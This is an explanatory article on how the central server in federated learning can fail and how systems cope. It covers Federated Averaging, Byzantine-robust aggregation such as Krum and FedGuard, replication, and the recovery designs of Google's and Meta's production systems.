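# Failure of the central server in federated learning

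## What the central server does and how it can fail

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data that many separate owners hold and do not want to pool. The owners, known as clients, may be millions of phones or a handful of hospitals. Each client trains a copy of the model on its own data and sends only the result to a central server, also known as the aggregator, which combines the results into the next version of the shared model. *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* (McMahan, Moore and colleagues, 2016) named the method. By 2019 Google was using it in its Gboard phone keyboard and Apple in keyboard and voice features, according to *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* (Avent, Kairouz and colleagues, 2019). The design is attractive because the raw data never reach the server, but nearly everything else passes through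 it.

### One round of Federated Averaging

Training proceeds in rounds. As Avent and colleagues describe it, the server first selects some of the eligible clients (a phone might qualify when it is idle, plugged in and on unmetered wi-fi). Each selected client downloads the current model and trains it on local data. The server then collects the updates and uses them to change the shared model. The server takes part in every step except the local training. A typical project on mobile devices involves 50 to 5,000 devices per round and 500 to 10,000 rounds, spread over one to ten days.

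The standard rule for combining the updates is Federated Averaging, a weighted mean in which clients with more data count for more:

$$w_{t+1} = \sum_{k \in S_t} \frac{n_k}{\sum_{j \in S_t} n_j}\, w_{t+1}^k$$

Here $S_t$ is the set of clients taking part in round $t$, $n_k$ is the number of training examples on client $k$, and $w_{t+1}^k$ is the model parameters that client $k$ returns. McMahan and colleagues write the sum over all clients. *From Euclidean to Graph-Structured Data* (Bourgerie, Girdzijauskas and Fodor, 2026) restates it over the sampled clients, which is the form a server needs when only some clients take part.

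Suppose the model has a single parameter, currently 2.0. Clients A, B and C hold 100, 300 and 600 examples, and after training they return 1.0, 2.0 and 3.0. The new model is 0.1 × 1.0 + 0.3 × 2.0 + 0.6 × 3.0 = 2.5. If C loses its connection before replying, the server averages the other two and gets 0.25 × 1.0 + 0.75 × 2.0 = 1.75. This model is probably worse for people whose data resemble C's, but training continues. If the server stops instead, there is no new model, and each client has only its own locally trained copy.

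### What the server holds

The most obvious loss when the central server fails is the shared model, and with it the progress from every completed round. Clients that took part recently may still have the version they downloaded, so the model can sometimes be recovered from one of them if the operator is willing to trust that client's copy.

The round number matters because it often sets the learning rate, which is the size of the steps taken in training. This rate usually shrinks as the model improves, so a server that restarts at round 1 with a model from round 5,000 will make clients take large steps again, which can undo fine adjustments. The server can also use the round number to identify updates that arrive late from earlier rounds.

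During a round, the server keeps track of which clients it has invited, which have replied, and the running sum of their updates. *Towards Federated Learning at Scale* (Bonawitz, Eichner et al., 2019) describes a Google production system that holds this temporary state in memory until the round is complete. If the state is lost, the clients lose one round of work.

Many servers also keep optimiser state. Reddi, Charles and colleagues (2020), in *Adaptive Federated Optimization*, treat the average change that the clients propose, $\Delta_t$, as a direction in which to move, and smooth it over time:

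$$m_t = \beta_1 m_{t-1} + (1-\beta_1)\Delta_t$$

In the example above, $\Delta_t$ is 0.5. If it stays at 0.5 every round and $\beta_1$ is 0.9, $m$ settles at 0.5. After a restart that resets $m$ to zero, $m$ is only 0.05 after the first round and about 0.33 after ten. The adaptive methods in the same paper also scale each step by a running record of the size of past changes, so losing both quantities distorts the steps less predictably. The model is preserved, but training follows a different path after the restart. Plain Federated Averaging, the special case in which the server applies the average change in full, avoids this problem because it stores neither quantity.

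Privacy accounting is a more serious matter. Some systems add random noise to the combined update so that the finished model is statistically similar whether or not any one person took part, a guarantee known as differential privacy. The guarantee holds for only a limited number of releases, so they have to be counted. Eichner, Ramage and colleagues (2024) point out in *Confidential Federated Computations* that a system which returns to an earlier saved state can run the same analysis again with fresh noise. Averaging the results reduces the noise, and four runs halve it. Correcting the count later does not undo the disclosure.

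The danger is greater with training methods that link the noise in one round to the noise in earlier ones. *Securing Private Federated Learning in a Malicious Setting* (Takagi and Hasegawa, 2025) studies one such method, DP-FTRL, which reaches the same privacy guarantee with less total noise but requires the server to remember past noise and each client's history of participation. An attacker who makes the server repeat a round with different clients can work out the earlier noise and recover clients' raw updates. The paper considers a malicious server, but an honest one that restarts from an old copy of its state could repeat a round by accident.

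Some systems use secure aggregation, a cryptographic protocol that reveals only the sum of the clients' updates. Clients hide their updates behind random masks, and the server also has to keep, until the round ends, the records needed to remove them. *SAFE* (2021) counts four exchanges of messages in the original protocol, from sharing keys to removing the masks. If the server loses its records partway through, it cannot remove the masks, and the round has to start again.

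### Crash, omission and Byzantine failures

Distributed systems researchers classify failures by how the failed participant behaves. In a crash failure, the participant stops and sends nothing more. In an omission failure, it keeps running but fails to send or receive some messages. In a Byzantine failure, it behaves arbitrarily, because of a fault or malice, and may send different messages to different participants. Each type of failure has very different consequences depending on whether it affects the server or a client.

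| | Crash | Omission | Byzantine |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Client** | The round loses one update, and the server averages the rest. | The client's update goes missing in some rounds, so its data count for less. | The client sends arbitrary values, which can pull the average off course. |
| **Server** | No new model appears, and training stops for every client. | Some clients never get the model, or some updates never enter the average. | The server can issue any model, drop any update, or give different clients different models. |

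The table shows two kinds of damage, loss of progress and loss of correctness. Loss of progress means that training stops, which is easy to notice. *Federated Learning in Food Research* (Fendor, van der Velden and colleagues, 2024) explains that a server crash stops training because nobody can combine the local results. Loss of correctness means that training continues but the model is wrong. In the example, a Byzantine server could announce 100 when the true average is 2.5, and A, B and C could not check it because none of them has the others' updates.

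Omission can cause either kind of damage. If a faulty link keeps C's updates from reaching the server in every round, each round still finishes and looks successful, but the result is 1.75 instead of 2.5. This matters most when the data are non-i.i.d., meaning their distribution differs between clients, because the other clients' data then don't make up for C's.

Early work on federated learning focused much more on the clients than on the server. McMahan and colleagues remark that the method still requires some trust in the server, and leave even silent and corrupted clients out of scope. Avent and colleagues call the server a potential single point of failure, meaning a component whose failure alone stops the whole system. However, their chapter on attacks and failures discusses three kinds of non-malicious failure (clients that fail to report, faults in the clients' data processing, and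 noisy updates) but not server crashes. They acknowledge that an attacker who controls the aggregator could easily corrupt the model, but set this case aside because the methods for detecting it seem similar in federated learning and in an ordinary data centre.

That is a fair point about methods, but it leaves out a difference in who bears the risk. In a data centre, one organisation usually owns both the server and the workers, while federated clients often depend on a server that belongs to someone else. Elsewhere in the survey, Avent and colleagues suggest a better reason to trust the server: its operator is often a well-known organisation with a reputation to protect. This is plausible for Google or Apple, but weaker for a group of hospitals with no natural host or for sensors in a field. The operator's reputation also doesn't prevent accidental failures such as power cuts.

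### Checkpointing, failover and replication

A checkpoint is a saved copy of the training state from which work can resume. TensorFlow's *tff.program.ProgramStateManager* saves numbered versions of a federated program's state and loads them again after a fault. The Vector Institute's *Source code for fl4health.checkpointing.state_checkpointer* can also store the optimiser, the learning-rate schedule and the training history, which covers several of the losses described above. Frequent checkpoints limit how much work a crash can destroy. A run of 1,000 rounds over five days averages about seven minutes per round, so a server that saves after every round would lose roughly that much work, plus the time it stays down. Checkpoints help much less against a Byzantine server, since they can save a corrupted model too. Takagi and Hasegawa consider servers that run inside a trusted execution environment,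 a protected area of a processor that the machine's owner cannot read. A crash permanently destroys any state kept only in that area, but saving checkpoints outside it creates another risk, because whoever controls the storage can return an old copy.

Failover means handing a failed component's role to another machine. The replacement needs a copy of the state, often the latest checkpoint, and the system needs a way to detect the failure. A common signal is a series of missed heartbeats, the short messages a working machine sends to show that it is still running. Meta's *Papaya* (2021) uses this method. However, a slow network looks the same as a crash. If a replacement takes over from a server that was only slow, two servers may issue different models for the same round, which is a correctness problem rather than just a delay. Failover designs therefore need a rule that leaves exactly one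 machine in charge. Large production systems also depend on a single machine in this way. *Totoro+* (2026) describes a layout common to frameworks from Google, Meta, Apple, IBM and LinkedIn, in which many machines share the work of aggregation under one Coordinator. Bonawitz and colleagues describe several Coordinators at Google, but each has its own population of devices, so any one model still depends on a single Coordinator at a time.

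State machine replication goes further and runs the same deterministic program on several machines, which agree on the order of its inputs. It usually requires 2f + 1 machines to tolerate f crash failures and 3f + 1 to tolerate f Byzantine failures, so tolerating a single failure takes three machines if it is a crash and four if it is Byzantine. With three machines, any two form a majority, and any two majorities share at least one machine, so a later majority always includes a machine that took part in the earlier decision. With four machines, one of them possibly Byzantine, each decision needs three votes. Any two groups of three share at least two machines, and at least one of those is not Byzantine.

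Federated training takes some work to fit into this scheme. The choice of clients and the privacy noise are random, so the replicas must agree on the random values too. Computers also round off after each addition, so two replicas that add the same updates in different orders can end up with slightly different models. Replicating something smaller is easier. Eichner and colleagues replicate the ledger that controls access to clients' data, using Raft, an agreement protocol for machines that may crash.

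### What redundancy buys

Ganguli, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Collaborative Inference with Vertically Split Data Over Dynamic Device Environments*, calculate the benefit of having several aggregators. In their setting, each device in a sensor network observes a different part of the same scene, and an aggregator combines the parts to make a prediction. They study failures while a trained model is in use, not during training, but the arithmetic applies to any task that one surviving aggregator can finish alone. If each aggregator fails independently with probability r, all K fail with probability r^K. At r = 0.3, which they regard as very high, a system with one aggregator produces no result 30% of the time. Two aggregators reduce this to 9%, three to 2.7%, and four to 0.81%.

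The experiments suggest that a few aggregators are enough for most of the gain in accuracy. On a fully connected network where 30% of the links had failed, average accuracy was 43% with one aggregator, 59.1% with four, and 59.4% when every device acted as one. Using every device needed about four times as many messages as using four. Because only links failed in this test, not whole devices, the results support the general idea of redundancy but don't test the formula.

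The figure of 0.0081 also holds only if one surviving replica is enough. If replicas must agree with each other, a majority of them must be working. At r = 0.3, three replicas lose their majority 21.6% of the time, and five lose it 16.3% of the time. Four replicas need three working machines and lose their majority 34.8% of the time, which is worse than the 30% for a single server. Replication makes far more sense for reliable machines. If each is down 1% of the time, three replicas lose their majority about 0.03% of the time.

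All of these figures depend on failures being independent. Multiplying 0.3 by itself is valid only if one aggregator's failure does not make the next more likely to fail. Machines that share a power supply, a software bug or an administrator's password do not fail independently. The sensors that Ganguli and colleagues have in mind probably don't either, since they cite extreme weather as one reason to expect failures, and a storm hits neighbouring devices together.

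Now suppose that each aggregator in the example still fails 30% of the time, but that a shared cause, such as a regional power cut, takes down all four at once 10% of the time. The rest of the time, each fails independently with probability 0.222, which keeps the individual rate at 0.3. The chance of losing all four is now 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.222⁴, or about 10.2%, more than twelve times the original figure. Doubling the number of aggregators to eight lowers the chance of losing them all only to 10.0%. Moving some of them to another region, out of reach of the same power cut, would lower it much more.

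## Krum: a defence against Byzantine clients that assumes a reliable server

Krum is one of the best-known defences against Byzantine participants in machine learning. Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues proposed it for distributed training in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning* (2017), and later researchers applied it to federated learning. Instead of averaging the updates, the server combines them with a robust aggregation rule, which limits the influence of a minority of arbitrary updates. Krum's guarantee covers only faulty workers. The server itself must work correctly, a requirement that Blanchard and colleagues discuss in a two-sentence footnote.

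Their model has one parameter server and n workers, which correspond to federated clients. Up to f of the workers may be Byzantine. In round t the server sends out the current parameters $x_t$. Each correct worker i returns a vector $V_i$, its estimate of the gradient, which is the direction in which the model's error rises fastest. The server combines the vectors with a function F and takes a step the opposite way:

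$$x_{t+1} = x_t - \gamma_t \, F(V_1, \dots, V_n)$$

Here $\gamma_t$ is the learning rate. If a worker sends nothing, the server treats its vector as zero. Byzantine workers know the function F, can see what the other workers send, and can coordinate the vectors they send. Few real attackers know that much, but a defence that holds against these workers also holds against weaker attackers and accidental faults.

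### Why one worker can control an average

Federated Averaging is a weighted sum, which makes it a linear rule. Blanchard and colleagues prove that no rule of this kind tolerates even one Byzantine worker. Take any linear rule with non-zero weights $\lambda_1, \dots, \lambda_n$, and suppose that worker n wants the result to be some vector U. It sends

$$V_n = \frac{1}{\lambda_n}\left(U - \sum_{i=1}^{n-1} \lambda_i V_i\right)$$

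When the server multiplies this by $\lambda_n$ and adds the other terms, they cancel and leave exactly U.

In the earlier example, client A has a weight of only 0.1, while B and C contribute 0.6 and 1.8 to the average. If A wants the new model to be 100, it sends 976, because 0.1 × 976 + 0.6 + 1.8 = 100. A's small weight doesn't protect the model, because A can make up for it by sending a larger number. The server could set A's weight to zero, but it would first need to know that A is Byzantine. An attacker who can't see the other updates can't control the result as precisely, but can still ruin the model by sending a very large number.

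### How Krum chooses an update

A natural alternative to averaging is to choose the worker's vector with the smallest total squared distance to all the others. This works against one Byzantine worker but fails against two. In the table below, workers 1 to 5 are correct and send values close to 1.1, while workers 6 and 7 are Byzantine and work together.

| Worker | Value sent | Total squared distance to all others | Krum score |
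|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 2,956 | 0.14 |
| 2 | 1.0 | 2,943 | 0.06 |
| 3 | 1.1 | 2,931 | 0.06 |
| 4 | 1.2 | 2,918 | 0.06 |
| 5 | 1.3 | 2,906 | 0.14 |
| 6 (Byzantine) | 10 | 2,376 | 232 |
| 7 (Byzantine) | 54.5 | 16,238 | 7,651 |

The average of all seven values is 10, about nine times the correct workers' average of 1.1. Choosing the value with the smallest total squared distance to the others also gives 10. Worker 7 pulls the average far from the correct values, and worker 6 sends exactly that average, which always has the smallest total.

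Another option is to examine every group of n − f vectors and keep the most tightly packed one. This resists attackers who send values far from the rest, but the number of groups grows too quickly to check them all. With 100 workers, 20 of them possibly Byzantine, there are about 5 × 10²⁰ groups.

Krum combines the two ideas at a manageable cost. It scores each vector by its squared distances to its nearest neighbours only:

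$$s(i) = \sum_{i \to j} \lVert V_i - V_j \rVert^2$$

The notation i → j means that $V_j$ is one of the n − f − 2 vectors closest to $V_i$. The server uses the vector with the lowest score and breaks ties by choosing the worker with the smallest identifier. In the example, n is 7 and f is 2, so each score covers three neighbours. For worker 2, the nearest values are 0.9, 1.1 and 1.2, so its score is 0.01 + 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.06. Worker 6 has no close neighbours, so its score is 232. Workers 2, 3 and 4 tie for the lowest score, so the server uses worker 2's value of 1.0.

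The guarantee requires n to exceed 2f + 2, so five workers are enough to tolerate one Byzantine worker, seven to tolerate two, and 100 to tolerate 48. Each correct vector has f + 1 vectors outside its neighbourhood, and at least one of those must be correct because only f workers are Byzantine. Any Byzantine vector inside the neighbourhood is therefore at least as close as some correct one, so attackers can't raise a correct vector's score by much. A Byzantine vector must have at least n − 2f − 2 correct vectors among its neighbours, and the condition makes that number at least one. Krum may therefore still select a Byzantine vector, but only one that is close to correct vectors. Blanchard and colleagues leave open whether a weaker condition would also suffice.

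### What the guarantee covers

Blanchard and colleagues call the property that they prove (α, f)-Byzantine resilience. It has two parts. On average, the output must point in roughly the same direction as the true gradient g:

$$\langle \mathbb{E}F, g \rangle \ge (1 - \sin\alpha)\,\lVert g \rVert^2 > 0$$

The output's second, third and fourth moments must also stay within limits set by those of a correct worker's estimate, so that occasional huge values don't disrupt training.

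Krum has this property only if the correct workers' estimates are accurate enough. If d is the number of parameters and σ measures the noise in each, the typical error of one estimate is √d·σ. This error, multiplied by a factor η(n, f), must be smaller than the length of the gradient, where

$$\eta(n,f) = \sqrt{2c + \frac{2f\,\big(c - 2 + f(c - 1)\big)}{c - f - 2}}$$

Here c = n − f, the smallest possible number of correct workers. For seven workers with two Byzantine, η is about 7.3, so the typical error has to stay below about 14% of the gradient's length. Workers can halve their error by using four times as many examples. But the gradient shrinks as the model approaches a good solution, and eventually the noise is too large for the condition to hold. The proof therefore shows convergence only to a region where the gradient is small compared with the noise. Inside that region, Byzantine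 workers can exploit the noise to bias Krum's choice.

The proof also assumes that correct workers draw their data independently from the same distribution, but federated clients usually don't. A hospital with unusual patients may send an update that is honest and useful but far from everyone else's, and Krum will not select it. Avent and colleagues raise this as a fairness problem, since a server that discards distant updates may treat a long tail of unusual users as noise.

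Krum also wastes work, since the server discards all but one vector. A variant called m-Krum repeats the selection and averages the m chosen vectors, as long as n − m stays above 2f + 2. With 20 workers and three possible attackers, it can average up to 11 vectors. Even basic Krum compares every pair of vectors, so doubling the number of workers roughly quadruples the server's work.

### The footnote about the server

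The number of Byzantine workers, f, doesn't include the server. Blanchard and colleagues write in the footnote, "The parameter server is assumed to be reliable," and add that classical state machine replication can remove this single point of failure. They don't design or test a replicated server.

The footnote is consistent with the rest of the paper because F is deterministic, as state machine replication requires. Machines that start with the same model and receive the same vectors therefore compute the same next model. In the table, three workers tie for the lowest score. Without a fixed rule for ties, one replica might choose 1.0 and another 1.2, and their models would then diverge. A Byzantine worker could send different vectors to different replicas, or reach some of them too late, but the replicas still use the same vectors because they first agree on their inputs. If up to s replicas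 may be Byzantine, a worker can safely accept a new model once s + 1 replicas have sent identical copies, because at least one of those replicas is correct.

Blanchard and colleagues explain why replication doesn't work for the workers. The workers could agree on a sample of data and each compute the update from it, but then every machine would repeat the same heavy computation, which defeats the purpose of sharing the work. They could instead agree to adopt an update that one worker proposes, but they couldn't check that the proposer had computed it correctly from real data. The first option is even harder in federated learning, because a replica of a hospital's client would need a copy of the patients' records. The paper therefore relies on replication, an existing technique, to protect the server and develops Krum for the workers.

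This division is less clear-cut in federated learning. The replicas also have to agree on the server's random choices. Krum needs each client's individual update to measure distances, but secure aggregation hides those updates. Avent and colleagues note that many robust rules use non-linear operations, and that in 2019 nobody knew in general which of them could run efficiently under secure aggregation. Replicating a server that runs Krum would expose every client's update to several machines instead of one. If one organisation owns all the replicas, they protect clients against a broken machine but not against a dishonest operator.

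### How common the assumption is

Katzef, Cullen and colleagues (2023) criticise this assumption in *Failure-tolerant Distributed Learning for Anomaly Detection in Wireless Networks*. They say that existing studies of crash and Byzantine failures in federated learning consider the clients, while "the server is assumed to be infallible". They have a reason to emphasise this gap, since their own method, Tol-FL, is meant to fill it, and they cite only a handful of papers for the claim. They also name several earlier papers that do consider server failure, some on federated learning and others on training without a server. Still, their description fits a large part of the literature.

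*Distributed Statistical Machine Learning in Adversarial Settings* (Chen, Su and Xu, 2017) was written with federated learning in mind. It presents a defence in which the server divides the updates into batches, averages each batch, and takes the geometric median of the averages. (The geometric median is the point with the smallest total distance to a set of points. For single numbers, it is the ordinary median.) Suppose six clients send 0.9, 1.0, 1.1, 1.3, 1.2 and −20, in batches of two. The batch averages are 0.95, 1.2 and −9.4, and their median is 0.95, so the result stays close to the honest updates even though the attacker ruins one batch. The method tolerates Byzantine faults in just under half of the clients. The attackers in this model know the server's program and even its random choices, but they can't corrupt the server.

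In a footnote in the same paper, Chen and colleagues note that practical systems use several networked servers because one would not have enough bandwidth. They assume a single server for ease of explanation and say that their algorithm also works with several. This differs from the point in the Krum paper, because servers that share the load can each be indispensable, and Chen and colleagues don't claim that training would survive the loss of one.

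The assumption also appears in federated reinforcement learning, where agents such as robots learn by trial and error and share what they learn. In *Fault-Tolerant Federated Reinforcement Learning with Theoretical Guarantee*, Fan, Ma and colleagues (2021) prove that their method converges when fewer than half of the agents fail at random or attack the system. They write that the central server "is assumed to be trustworthy". Unlike Krum's server, it runs its own trials after filtering the agents' gradients, and uses them to refine the update over a random number of steps. The simple argument for replicating Krum's server does not apply here, because the server's output depends on more than the agents' messages and replicas would have to share the results of those trials to stay consistent.

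Research on accidental failures also focuses on clients. In *Federated Learning*, a widely read early survey, Li, Talwalkar and colleagues (2019) discuss fault tolerance only for devices that drop out. They warn that ignoring these devices can bias the model against people in places with poor connections. They also consider networks without a central server, but to relieve a communication bottleneck rather than to protect against a crash. In the other large survey of 2019, Avent and colleagues list only client-side problems as non-malicious failures.

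*Keep It Simple* (Huang, Sohail and colleagues, 2023) studies federated learning in rural areas, with three to six clients that detect weeds or wildlife. The clients lose power, lose only the upload or download half of a connection, run with the wrong settings, or train on mislabelled data. The paper's subtitle limits it to unreliable clients, so it leaves out the server deliberately. But unstable power would be just as troublesome for a server in the same area.

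In *Revealing the influence of participant failures on model quality* (March 2026), Stricker, Bermbach and Zirpins study federations of a few organisations, where a missing participant is hard to replace. They name crashed coordinators and faulty configurations as possible failures and acknowledge that centralised designs are susceptible to single points of failure, but their experiments cover only participants. Their list of the most commonly reported failures in federated learning contains participant crashes, network failures, slow participants and Byzantine participants, but no server crashes.

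No survey appears to have counted how many robustness papers leave out server failure. The nearest substitute is a table in *Byzantine Fault Tolerance in Distributed Machine Learning* (Bouhata, Moumen and colleagues, 2022), which describes 22 methods for synchronous training and sorts them by technique (filtering out bad updates, adding redundant computation, or using a blockchain). Only two of the 22 descriptions, for GuanYu and LiuBei, mention Byzantine servers. At least two more methods, LearningChain and BRIDGE, are for decentralised training. This rough count relies on one-line descriptions and covers distributed machine learning in general, but it suggests that only a minority of methods address faulty servers. A more recent survey, *Upholding Robustness in Federated Learning* (2026), says that earlier surveys usually look at robustness from a single angle. Its examples are security,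 non-i.i.d. data, privacy and aggregation, and do not include server availability.

*A Systematic Literature Review on Federated Machine Learning* (2020) reports that concerns about reliability mostly involve adversarial or Byzantine attacks on the central server, which expose the single point of failure. This seems to contradict Katzef and colleagues, but the two may be describing different things. Clients that send harmful updates, the attack Krum was built to resist, are also attacking the server in a sense. The review's finding also concerns attacks, so it is little evidence about ordinary crashes.

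A clearer exception is *Flotilla* (2025), a software framework for running federated learning on devices with different capabilities. It treats server failures as less common than client failures but still possible, and gives power cuts and failed virtual machines as examples. The framework can restart a session on a second server from a checkpoint or from state stored elsewhere. The second server has to connect to the same message broker to find the clients, so the broker must survive too. Flotilla and the checkpointing tools described earlier suggest that people who build federated systems plan for server crashes more often than people who design robust aggregation rules. The claim that robustness research leaves out the server is therefore well supported for work on aggregation rules and unreliable clients, but too broad for the whole field.

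### Why researchers leave the server out

Blanchard and colleagues justify assuming a reliable server by pointing to replication as an existing solution. Avent and colleagues similarly acknowledge that general techniques from distributed computing may help, but say that they are interested in ones more specialised to federated learning. This is a sensible way to divide research, although it doesn't guarantee that anyone will check that the general techniques work on a federated server.

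Clients also fail more often than the server, and the operator has less control over them. Avent and colleagues expect at least 5% of the devices in a typical round of training on phones to fail or drop out. A method that can't handle this is useless in practice, so it makes sense to study client failures first. However, the damage a failure does also matters, and a server crash does far more damage than a client failure.

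Chen and colleagues focus on clients because, they say, outsiders can easily reprogram the devices of individual data owners, whereas system design, hardware and monitoring protect training inside a cloud. The server represents the cloud in their model, which is probably why they trust it, though they don't say so outright.

Katzef and colleagues suggest that server failure gets less analysis because the server is essential in so many designs. Researchers experimenting on standard federated learning have little left to compare once the server stops.

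Two further reasons for leaving out the server seem likely, though none of these authors cites them as reasons. One is that an aggregation rule needs a machine to run it. The Krum theorem describes what happens when a server computes F on a set of vectors, some of them false. A Byzantine server can ignore F, and no improvement to the rule will prevent that. Anyone who designs a better rule in effect assumes a server that will follow it.

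The other is the way researchers run experiments. Avent and colleagues observe that most researchers have neither a production system nor millions of devices, so they rely on simulations. In a typical simulation, the server is the main program. In Huang and colleagues' pseudocode for Federated Averaging, for example, the server runs the loop over rounds, and the loop calls each client as a function. A researcher can simulate a client dropping out by skipping one call, but simulating a server crash requires stopping the loop, which ends the experiment unless someone has also written a recovery procedure. Katzef and colleagues hint at this connection when they complain that earlier work keeps the server active throughout a simulation.

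Large companies have an operational reason as well, since their production systems can restart failed server processes automatically.

### Robust aggregation since Krum

Later work has undermined Krum's central assumption that malicious updates lie far from the others. Avent and colleagues had already cited work in which several Byzantine-resilient rules did little to stop attacks on federated models. *FedGuard* (Jiang, Shen and colleagues, 2025) describes how attackers have since learned to craft updates that closely resemble honest ones, so rules that compare updates accept them. Krum and related rules, including the median and the trimmed mean (an average that leaves out the extreme values), also stop working when half or more of the clients are malicious. Highly non-i.i.d. data make these rules even less effective because honest updates are then far apart too.

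Many newer defences give the server some trusted data to check the clients against. In FLTrust, the server trains on a small clean dataset and gives more weight to clients whose updates point in a similar direction to its own. Jiang and colleagues report that this can work with up to about 60% malicious clients.

Their own method, FedGuard, extends this idea with a classifier that detects poisoned models. Before federated training begins, the server prepares a small public dataset and trains practice models on it, some honestly and some with known attacks. It then trains the classifier to tell the two groups apart by how confident each model is about the public examples. During federated training, every client must include these examples in its local data. Poisoned models tend to be less confident about them, and the server excludes any client the classifier flags. In tests on handwritten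 digits, clothing and traffic signs, FedGuard outperformed earlier defences with 90% of the clients malicious and seven kinds of attack in every round. Because the classifier learns from known attacks, its performance against new ones is harder to predict.

*Bant* (2025) objects that some methods that use trusted data need the server to hold a representative sample of all the clients' data, which is unrealistic and undermines the privacy that federated learning is supposed to provide. Jiang and colleagues partly address this objection by using a smaller amount of trusted data than earlier methods and getting it from public sources or by manual labelling.

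FLTrust and FedGuard both require more of the server than Krum does. Krum needs only the current round's updates and the value of f, so a replacement server can run it immediately. A replacement for FedGuard's server also needs the public dataset, the reference model and the trained classifier, so the checkpoint should include all three. If someone tampers with the classifier, the server could admit the attackers and exclude the honest clients while appearing to work normally. Jiang and colleagues rule this out by treating the server as "a trusted entity", as Blanchard and colleagues did eight years earlier.

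## Google's and Meta's production systems: restarting failed server processes

Google and Meta have published descriptions of their federated learning servers, and both companies treat server crashes as routine. Each divides the server into several kinds of process, and the surviving processes replace any that fail. A crash then usually loses seconds or minutes of work, so engineers at these companies have good reason to consider the server reliable. This reliability comes from surrounding infrastructure that many federated deployments lack.

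### Google's server as a set of replaceable processes

The 2019 design that Bonawitz and colleagues describe is built from actors, small programs that affect each other only by sending messages. An actor handles one message at a time and can create other actors, on the same machine or in another data centre. The design has four main kinds of actor. In the table, a population is all the devices working on one learning problem, such as predicting the next word on a keyboard.

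| Actor | Job | Effect of a crash |
|---|---|---|
| **Selector** | Accepts connections from devices and forwards some of them to Aggregators | The round loses the devices connected to that Selector. |
| **Aggregator** | Adds up the updates from its share of the devices | The round loses the devices connected to that Aggregator. |
| **Master Aggregator** | Runs the rounds of one training task and combines the Aggregators' sums | The current round fails, and the Coordinator restarts it. |
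| **Coordinator** | Schedules the tasks for one population and creates the Master Aggregators | The Selectors detect the loss and start a new Coordinator. |

According to Bonawitz and colleagues, keeping a round's updates in memory until the Master Aggregator has combined them all avoids the delay of writing to distributed storage and leaves no log of individual updates for an attacker inside the data centre to steal. But if a Master Aggregator crashes, the Coordinator has to rerun the whole round from the last saved model.

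Replacing a Coordinator is harder, because several Selectors may detect the crash at the same time and each start a replacement, leaving more than one Coordinator in charge of the same model. Google prevents this by having every Coordinator register with a shared locking service that records a single owner for each population, so the restart happens exactly once.

The system depends on the locking service instead. Bonawitz and colleagues don't explain how that service survives crashes, but services of this kind usually run on several machines that use Raft or a similar protocol. If Google's does too, the company has applied state machine replication to a very small part of the system, the record of which process is in charge. Training runs on ordinary processes that can restart after a crash.

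### The cost of a lost round

Google trained its next-word model for the Gboard keyboard in 3,000 rounds over five days, an average of 2.4 minutes per round. The server saves the model after every round, so a crash delays training by at most about one round, plus the time needed to start a new process.

If the server saved less often, each crash would destroy much more training. Checkpoints taken every 100 rounds would be four hours apart, so a crash at a random moment would destroy two hours of training on average. Five crashes during the run would destroy about ten hours, compared with at most 12 minutes when the server saves every round.

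Frequent saving takes few resources because the model is small. Its roughly 1.4 million parameters take up less than 6 megabytes at four bytes each. The server also doesn't need to save the updates themselves, since the new model already contains their combined effect.

Outside the large companies, this kind of recovery is less common. *Flotilla* (2025) reports that none of the leading open frameworks it examined could save the shared model to disk and restart a session from it without extra code, although Flower offered sample code for saving. Flotilla itself saved its state every five rounds in most of its experiments. If rounds took as long as Gboard's, a crash would lose up to 12 minutes of training.

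Flotilla can also copy every change in its state to a database on another machine, so that a replacement server can continue from the middle of a round. This loses less work, but if the server crashes after recording only some of a set of related changes, the replacement has to determine which parts of the saved state are reliable. Google's rule avoids this problem because a saved model always comes from a finished round.

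### Client dropout and the margin for it

Clients fail far more often than server processes. Bonawitz and colleagues report that on average 6% to 10% of devices drop out of a round because of computing errors, network failures or changes in eligibility (for example, when someone picks up the phone). The server therefore invites 130% of the devices it needs. If it needs 300 updates, it invites 390 devices. On average, 23 to 39 of them drop out, which leaves at least 351, so the server can ignore the slowest.

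If all 3,000 rounds of the keyboard model had been this size, the server would have sent 1.17 million invitations and lost between 70,000 and 117,000 devices. Researchers could use the published dropout figures in their simulations, and this probably helped draw their attention to clients.

Neither Bonawitz and colleagues nor *Papaya*, Meta's description of its own system, reports how often server processes crash. The closest evidence is a graph in the Google paper that covers one population over three days. It plots successful rounds alongside those that ended in failure, a retry or an abort, and the unsuccessful outcomes are "too low to be visible". This is encouraging, but it doesn't give a crash rate. A round can fail because too few devices reply, and it can still succeed after losing one Aggregator.

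Each crash loses so little work that the missing figure is not very important. Even if a Master Aggregator crashed once an hour, repeating the lost work would take at most 4% of the training time. If checkpoints were four hours apart, the same crash rate would make it very hard to finish a run.

The margin for client dropout also covers some server crashes. If the 390 devices are spread evenly over ten Aggregators and one crashes, the round loses 39 devices. If 10% of the others drop out, 316 remain, which is still enough. Two crashes would leave only 281. When Google's system uses secure aggregation, each Aggregator runs the protocol separately for its own devices, so a crash doesn't spoil the other groups' sums. Because the server is divided this way, many server failures affect a round only as client dropout would, and federated learning already handles client dropout well.

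### Heartbeats and reassignment in Papaya

A server that invites extra devices and closes the round early discards some of its most useful data, because the slowest phones often hold the most training examples. Meta designed Papaya partly to avoid this loss. *Papaya* measures the effect with perplexity, a language-model score where lower is better. For clients around the 99th percentile by amount of data, perplexity was 47.8 when the server waited for every device and 73.2 when it invited 30% extra and dropped the slowest.

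Papaya can work without rounds. Each client trains at its own pace, and the server produces a new model whenever a set number of updates has arrived, which was 100 in several of the experiments. Each training task stays with one Aggregator until that Aggregator fails or becomes overloaded. A single Coordinator assigns tasks to Aggregators and clients to tasks, and the Selectors use a map of these assignments to route each client to the right Aggregator. If a Selector fails or has an outdated map, the client tries another Selector.

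In Papaya, Aggregators send regular heartbeats to the Coordinator. If an Aggregator misses several, the Coordinator gives its tasks to other Aggregators and sends the Selectors a new map of the assignments. The first Aggregator may only have been slow, so Papaya uses sequence numbers to detect outdated assignments. For example, Aggregator A might hold the keyboard task under assignment 7 when a network fault delays its heartbeats. The Coordinator then gives the task to Aggregator B as assignment 8, and when A reports again under assignment 7, the Coordinator tells it to stop.

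Both Aggregators may be working on the task until that report arrives. New clients should already be going to B, but *Papaya* doesn't explain what stops A from releasing one more model in the meantime. Google's locking service deals with a similar danger one level higher, when a new Coordinator takes over.

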